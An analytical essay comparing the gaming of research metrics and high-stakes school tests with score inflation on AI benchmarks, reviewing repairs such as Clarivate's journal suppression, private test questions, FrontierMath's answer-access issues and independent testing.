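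The impact factor has lasted for about 50 years, whereas benchmarks become saturated quickly. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) cites a study of sixty language-model benchmarks, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026), as evidence that saturation is now the norm. Researchers respond by creating new benchmarks. This gives developers less time to learn each test's weaknesses, but it also prevents anyone from following one score for decades, as researchers did with the h-index and scientific awards, so a slow decline in what scores mean would be harder to see. A new benchmark in the same format may also reward the same narrow preparation.

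Citations and benchmarks also differ in how many contestants they rank. Millions of researchers publish papers, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists only eight laboratories that were at or near the frontier of AI between 2023 and 2026. In a ranking of 1,000 researchers, a cheat who moves from last place to first changes the order of 0.2% of the pairs. In a ranking of eight laboratories, the same move changes 25% of the pairs. A small field also lacks comparison groups like the Italian professors who had already qualified. But eight companies are much easier to audit than millions of scientists.

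### School tests as a closer comparison

School testing resembles AI testing more closely than citation counting does. Teachers can drill pupils on the kinds of questions they expect, most questions have a right answer, and the authorities can write new questions.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor American school district that published each school's test results. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

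The schools' scores were in grade equivalents, on which 3.7 was average for third-grade pupils at that time of year. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. The median fell to 3.7 when the new test was introduced, partly because pupils were now compared with a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990 the published median had climbed back to about 4.3, but when pupils took the old test again that year, the median school scored only 3.83.

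About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. The last two columns of the table show how the median pupil compared with pupils nationally, after an adjustment for the old test's outdated norms.

| Subject | Median school on old test, 1986 | Median school on old test, 1990 | Median pupil on district's test, 1990 | Median pupil on old test, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.83 | 67th percentile | 51st percentile |
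| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.4 | 48th percentile | 35th percentile |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.4 | 42nd percentile | 38th percentile |

The fall on the old test does not prove that pupils knew less in 1990 than in 1986, because preparation had probably inflated the 1986 scores too. The comparison between the two tests in 1990 is better evidence. The gap was large in mathematics and small in reading, where scores on the new test had hardly risen since its introduction.

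Koretz and colleagues also gave 136 pupils a second version of the district's mathematics test, with different questions in the same style. The median pupil was at the 78th percentile on both versions, so teachers probably hadn't drilled pupils on the exact questions, and pupils seem to have tried just as hard when the result didn't count. However, practice from the first test could have hidden a small drop in scores. Another group took a test of the same material that included open-ended questions. They scored 15 percentile points lower on it than on the district's test, even after the researchers used results from two other districts to adjust for the new test's difficulty.

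Matched tests such as GSM1k, whose problems closely imitate those in the original benchmark, can detect memorised answers. But a model prepared for one style of question could pass such a test and still do badly on the same subject in another style.

The gap in the district was especially wide at the top. The highest school median in mathematics was 8.4 on the district's new test, but no school scored above 5.1 on the old one. The new test's scale stretched out high scores, which explains some of that difference.

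Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that the researchers never identified the district or the tests, having promised to keep both confidential. He also argues that lax security inflates scores, whatever the stakes. His evidence comes from John Cannell, a physician who discovered in the 1980s that every American state was reporting above-average results on national elementary school tests. Only one of the tests Cannell examined carried formal rewards or penalties, but schools often ran the tests without outside supervision and could look at the questions beforehand.

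But administrators were advertising those scores as evidence of their own success, so they did have a reason to raise them. Phelps's evidence suggests that a weak incentive is enough to make people cheat when cheating is easy. That should worry people who rely on public benchmarks, since anyone can download the questions and often the answers.

### The Texas state test and the national assessment

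*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas's state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which schools had little reason to prepare for. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes pay. NAEP tests a sample of pupils across the country and has no consequences for them or their teachers.

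Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on pupils' race or ethnicity. On NAEP they rose by only 0.13 to 0.15, about as much as in the rest of the country. Texas made real progress in fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain, but scores on the state test rose much more.

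The gap between black and white pupils also differed between the tests. On the state test it shrank quickly, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP, which had grown slightly. This could be because poorer schools prepared pupils intensively for the state test, or because many white pupils were already near its maximum score and had little room to improve.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. But schools' average scores on the state test had correlations of only −0.07 to 0.21 with their averages on the other three tests, even though those three had correlations of at least 0.71 with one another. If the same were true across Texas, the state test would have been nearly useless for ranking schools.

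Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that 20 schools are far too few to support such a conclusion, especially as they were not representative. Scores from all Texas schools showed the usual link with poverty, but scores from the 20 schools did not. The article adds that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test designed around their state's curriculum, and that the researchers ignored differences in pupils' backgrounds. Education Week (2000) describes an earlier analysis in which Texas and North Carolina made the largest average gains in the country on seven NAEP tests between 1990 and 1996.

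The objection about the 20 schools is strong. The curriculum probably explains some of the extra gain on the state test, but it's less clear why better reading instruction would have so little effect on a general reading test. But high stakes don't always make a test less informative. After Brazil's universities adopted the ENEM, its scores better predicted who would graduate.

### What AI researchers choose to work on

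High stakes can also change what schools teach. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes early studies in which teachers neglected higher-order thinking when the tests covered only simple skills. The equivalent worry about AI is that researchers work on whatever has a benchmark, and new test questions can't reveal whether they do.

Benchmarks for AI agents cover some fields of work much more than others. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 of these benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, made up only 1.4% of the tasks, and legal work, which is 70% digital, made up 0.3%.

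Wang and colleagues call benchmarks a primary driver of agent development, but did not measure any developer's spending, staff or training data. Laboratories may focus on programming because customers pay for it or better programming helps with many other kinds of work. Benchmark designers may favour programming because the results are easy to check.

There is better evidence that academic research converged on fewer datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) examined 26,691 papers on 133 types of task. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. Adjusted for factors such as the size and age of each field, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median in 2020 was 0.60, which is what a field with five datasets would have if researchers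 used them 56, 20, 14, 8 and 2 times. The trend was weaker in language research, and the data end before the rise of chatbots. Concentration isn't necessarily harmful, because shared datasets make results easier to compare.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, partly blame benchmarks for the concentration of AI research on neural networks. After AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, research on neural networks soared while work on other methods stagnated. Koch and Peterson argue that when a contribution's value depends on beating the best score, the safest career choice is to make a small improvement to the leading method. They also point to powerful graphics chips, large datasets and money from technology companies, which favoured neural networks too. Still, they credit benchmarking with helping the field to progress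 faster than ever, and Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls its success in driving progress undeniable.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that this narrowing is harmful because some ideas become valuable only later, for a purpose nobody foresaw, and a field that rewards benchmark scores may abandon them too early. One of their examples is neural networks, which fell out of favour around 2000 when other methods scored better. But neural networks returned to favour by winning a benchmark contest. Ideas that disappeared for good would be better evidence, but nobody knows what they would have achieved.

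Other claims are more speculative. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems may still struggle to keep learning over long periods partly because the field lacks a strong benchmark for it. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that attention to research ideas became much more unequal after 2017. But Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, that year, and a breakthrough could have had the same effect without benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many of the benchmarks developers highlight are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. It argues that companies use these scores for marketing, but a company can choose which scores to advertise without changing what it works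 on.

None of these studies tracked laboratories' staff and spending before and after a benchmark became popular and compared them with the resources devoted to a similar skill that had no benchmark. Showing that a benchmark distorted research would require that comparison.

### How much the comparison adds to direct evidence

Evidence from citations is most useful before anyone has tested a benchmark directly. Suppose that someone concludes from the history of citations that a new benchmark has an 80% chance of being badly inflated. Testers then write new questions in several formats and find no drop in scores. If they would get this result 10% of the time with an inflated benchmark and 90% of the time with a sound one, the chance that the benchmark is inflated falls to

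(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

A second, independent test with the same result would reduce it to about 5%. A person who had started at 50% would be at about 1%, so the two would nearly agree. I invented these figures to illustrate how quickly good direct evidence can outweigh an analogy.

Such evidence now exists for many scores and rankings. DeepSeek's six-point drop on the disguised tasks is better evidence of whether its SWE-bench Verified score is inflated than any finding about Italian professors. The comparison with citations matters more for new benchmarks and for models that outsiders cannot test.

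Direct evidence on whether benchmarks distort research is very thin, and the citation record adds little, because experts still disagree about whether paying for publications harmed Australian science. Citation research is more useful as a guide to method. The most convincing study of Italian self-citation compared professors who had a lot to gain with colleagues who had little, and studies of AI developers rarely have such a comparison group.

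## Repairs tried in research evaluation and in AI testing

People in research evaluation and AI testing have tried to make scores harder to inflate. Each repair blocks some ways of inflating a score but leaves others open, and most make the score more expensive to produce or less convenient to use. Clarivate, which publishes journal impact factors, decides which citations count and can change its rules every year. No single body has that power over all AI benchmarks, although the organisers of each one can change their own test.

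### Self-citations and suppressed journals

One repair is to exclude a journal's citations to itself from its impact factor. Suppose a journal has 100 citable items and 200 citations, 150 of them from its own articles. Without self-citations, its impact factor falls from 2.0 to 0.5, and its editor gains nothing by pressing authors to cite it. But citations from cooperating journals, or from other publications that the editors control, still count, as happened at IJNSNS, an applied mathematics journal. The repair also hurts honest journals in small specialities, where one journal may publish most of the relevant papers.

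Clarivate still counts self-citations, but it ranks every journal with and without them and withholds the impact factor if the distortion is extreme. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 such journals, 16 for self-citation and 4 for citation stacking. Self-citations made up 49% to 92% of the counted citations in the first group. The *Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering* had the largest shift in rank, 43%.

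The stacking cases were two pairs of journals. In one pair, *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the counted citations to *Chemical Methodologies*, and 87% of all its citations to that journal were to articles from the two years that counted. Clarivate suppressed both the journal that gave the citations and the one that received them. Suppressing both gives editors a reason to look for suspicious citations to other journals, but it can also punish a journal whose editors knew nothing about the citations. Clarivate told Retraction Watch (2024), a news site that covers retracted papers, that it does not presume a motive or accuse the journals of wrongdoing.

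Clarivate rarely suppresses journals. It suppressed 33 in 2020, 3 in 2022, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. The number rose in 2024 partly because Clarivate had added 7,200 journals to that edition. The 2026 edition covers 22,643 journals, according to Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026), so 20 would be less than 0.1% of them. Chorus and Waltman found that 5.6% of journals in 2015 had a bias ratio above 3. A high ratio doesn't prove manipulation, but the difference between the two percentages suggests that suppression catches only the most extreme cases. The counts don't show whether the threat of suppression deters other editors, who may have learned to stay just below the limit.

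Retraction Watch (2025) notes that suppression can also harm researchers who published in the journal. Clarivate can impose a heavier penalty by removing a journal from its citation database, as it did with the medical journal *Cureus*. The threat of removal may have more effect than suppression. Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* describes how one very large journal regained its normal status after a clean-up.

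Since 2024 Clarivate has also published impact factors to one decimal place instead of three. An algebra journal's rise from 0.414 to 0.421, which earned it a congratulatory announcement, would no longer be visible. But journals with the same rounded figure now share a rank, so some single citations can now affect rank more. If a journal with 100 citable items goes from 144 citations to 145, its published impact factor rises from 1.4 to 1.5 and it passes every journal it was tied with.

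### Citations to and from retracted papers

Since the 2025 edition, Clarivate has left citations to and from retracted papers out of the impact factor. The retracted papers themselves stay in the denominator, so a journal can't raise its average by retracting uncited papers. In an example from Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), a journal with 10 citable items loses 2 of its 10 citations, and its impact factor falls from 1.0 to 0.8. A journal with 1,015 items that loses 4 of 4,810 citations stays at 4.7. In the first year the rule affected 1% of journals, and none of them lost its impact factor.

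The rule is a weak defence against paper mills because it gives publishers little time to act. The 2025 impact factor counts citations in papers published in 2025, and Clarivate excludes only papers whose retraction was on record by 31 December of that year. A publisher therefore has to discover and retract a fake paper in the year it appears, or the citations it contains will still count. Clarivate has more time to exclude citations *to* a fake paper, because a journal's articles count for two years after they appear.

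The rule may also make some editors more reluctant to retract, because a journal that retracts a heavily cited article now loses that article's citations but still counts the article in the denominator.

### Screening highly cited researchers

Universities as well as scientists have a reason to want places on Clarivate's annual list of Highly Cited Researchers, because the Shanghai ranking of universities counts how many people on the list each one employs. Clarivate starts with researchers who wrote papers among the most cited 1% in their field and year. It then removes people for reasons such as unusual levels of self-citation or group citation, retractions for misconduct, and implausibly high output.

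Clarivate excluded about 500 researchers from its Highly Cited Researchers list in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, more than 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025). The 2025 exclusions equal about a third of the 6,868 people who made that year's list. Clarivate also made its checks stricter and began applying them to everyone, so the increase doesn't show that gaming grew at the same rate.

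Some evidence supports looking at self-citations and retractions together. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Baas, 2025) reports that 3.3% of about 217,000 top-cited scientists had at least one retracted paper, and that these scientists tended to cite themselves more than the rest. But a retraction can also follow an honest mistake.

Mathematics was a harder problem because mathematicians receive relatively few citations and work on many separate topics, so a small network of colleagues who cite one another can dominate the field. Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list for two years and restored it in 2025, after filtering out suspicious papers. It also asked the mathematician Domingo Docampo to check its nominees with his own algorithm, which accounts for the quality of the citing source, and the results agreed. That is reassuring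 about manipulation, but it doesn't show that the list contains the best mathematicians, because both methods rely on citations.

*Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) explains that Clarivate keeps its exact thresholds secret because publishing them might encourage gaming. The same page says the company can't respond to requests to review individual cases, so a scientist whom the screen wrongly excludes has little chance of finding out why.

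### Making the numbers matter less

Even after these repairs, scientists and editors have a reason to raise their numbers. Evaluators can change how they calculate a number or what they reward, but this gives people a new target. Norway, for example, paid more for publications in better journals, and fractional credit divides citations among co-authors. Three other reforms were meant to weaken the reward for high numbers.

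The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks funders and universities not to use impact factors to judge individual papers or scientists. It mainly covers journal metrics, so a university can follow it and still count a scientist's citations. The 2022 European agreement behind the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) goes further. Its signatories commit to relying mainly on expert judgement and giving up inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index. Neither document is legally binding.

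China's education and science ministries had more power over the institutions they addressed. In February 2020 they told universities and research institutes to stop paying bonuses for papers in indexed journals and stop basing promotions directly on paper counts and impact factors. Evaluators were supposed to read a few representative works instead. The rules targeted payments like the 84,000 yuan a Beijing institute had offered for a single paper.

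There is little good evidence on what these reforms achieved. More than a decade after DORA, Retraction Watch still describes universities as relying on impact factors in tenure and promotion decisions. The evidence from China is ambiguous. Clarivate excluded 432 potential awards in 2025 because of extreme output, and Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025) reports that most of the researchers were based in China. But the list covers 11 years of papers, many of them published before the 2020 rules. A better test would compare Chinese institutions that used to pay large bonuses with those that paid none, before and after 2020.

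If scientists' careers no longer depended on an indicator, they would have little reason to try to raise it by citing themselves, buying citations or choosing safer research. But committees would still have to choose between candidates, and reading their work takes far more time than checking an h-index. In Italy, the thresholds also replaced a system with a reputation for favouritism.

### Repairs to AI tests

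AI testers have mostly tried to protect the test rather than reduce its importance. The table shows what each of their main repairs can and can't do.

| Repair | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on the questions | Practice on similar questions, best-of-N selection | Fewer people can find errors |
| New questions | Memorised answers to old questions | Practice on similar questions, best-of-N selection | Writing them, and loss of comparison with old scores |
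| Independent testing | Misreported scores and flattering settings | Leaked questions, best-of-N selection | Staff and computing |
| Disclosing how many versions a developer tested | Hidden best-of-N selection | Leaked questions, practice on similar ones | Developers reveal their failures |
| Retiring worn-out tests | Decisions based on a useless score | The same problems on the next test | Loss of a long record |

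Developers can use best-of-N selection even when the test questions are private, because they need only the scores. On a private test of 100 questions, a model with a true score of 50% would get scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If errors were independent, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 8 points above its true score on average.

### Who holds the answers to FrontierMath

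Private questions also have to be kept from the developers whose models are being tested. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, but Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to all their solutions except 50 that Epoch would hold back. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Even without training on it, however, a company that has the answers can score as many versions of a model as it likes and release the best.

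Epoch promised to tell contributors about sponsors in future, and it used the held-back problems to check OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the three easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 others. On Tier 4, it did better on the problems OpenAI did not have, solving 55% of those 20 and 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had.

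Neither gap was statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions, which is evidence against a large advantage from having the answers. A smaller advantage could have gone undetected, because the margin of error on the gap in the easier tiers is about 15 points. The model also solved one Tier 4 problem apparently with the help of a 2011 paper that the problem's author hadn't known about, so keeping a problem secret doesn't guarantee that solving it requires new work.

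Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a later collection of unsolved problems. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions, but commits to giving access uniformly and never exclusively to one company. This should keep the ranking fairer, although every developer could still practise against the checker.

Keeping the questions secret may also have let errors go unnoticed. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If every one of those errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4. Publishing the questions does not solve the problem, since SWE-bench Verified was public and also contained many flawed tasks.

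### Linking old and new versions

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, while the 5% from July 2025 was on the original, so part of the rise comes from the corrections. The simplest way to learn how scores on the two versions compare is to give both versions to the same model.

Suppose model A scores 60% on an old test and 45% on its replacement, and a newer model B scores 55% on the replacement. The new test seems to be about 15 points harder, so B would probably have scored about 70% on the old one. Comparing B's 55% with A's original 60% would make it look as if models had got worse.

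This fails if A's old score was inflated. If leaked answers added 8 points to it, the new test is only 7 points harder and B's equivalent score is 62%. Organisers can reduce the problem by including some of the same secret questions in both versions, or by using models that finished training before the old questions appeared. They should also use several models, because the difference in difficulty may depend on a model's ability, as it did with the new ImageNet photographs.

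Epoch tested a selection of notable older models on the corrected FrontierMath. Their scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Epoch has also built a test from unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem, so testing one model can cost up to $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems, or 3%. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the problems have now been solved. As of late October, every model Epoch had tested had a published training cutoff earlier than any of these solutions, but future models may learn them from the web.

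### Independent testers, disclosure and retirement

Independent testing has caught one misleading score and confirmed several others. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath. BusinessGhana reports that this was probably an upper limit, from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI later released, and that Epoch AI then published its own test of o3. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch found no significant difference between its own results and those the laboratories reported. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The GPQA results show that the laboratories reported their scores fairly, but Epoch used the same questions as the laboratories, so any leaked answers would have raised both sets of scores.

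Testers also need money for computing and for experts to write problems, and some of it comes from the companies they test, as it did with FrontierMath. A tester that refuses such money has to find another source.

It would take much less work for developers to disclose how many versions they tested. With that number, readers could use Yang and Chen's method to judge whether luck might explain a lead. But few developers disclose it, and Arena still lets companies test many versions in private. Disclosure would also require a definition of "version", since a developer could try dozens of variants on its own similar test and submit only one.

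Retiring a benchmark works only if developers agree to stop using its scores. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, other companies could still advertise their results on it. The benchmark OpenAI recommended in its place also turned out to have serious flaws.

Developers would have the least reason to game a test that didn't affect sales or prestige. Researchers could detect inflated scores in Texas partly because schools had little to gain from the national assessment. An AI equivalent might be a private test used to track the progress of the whole field, with no individual model's score published. Developers would have little reason to train for it, select versions that did well on it or steer their research towards it, but customers could not use it to choose a model.
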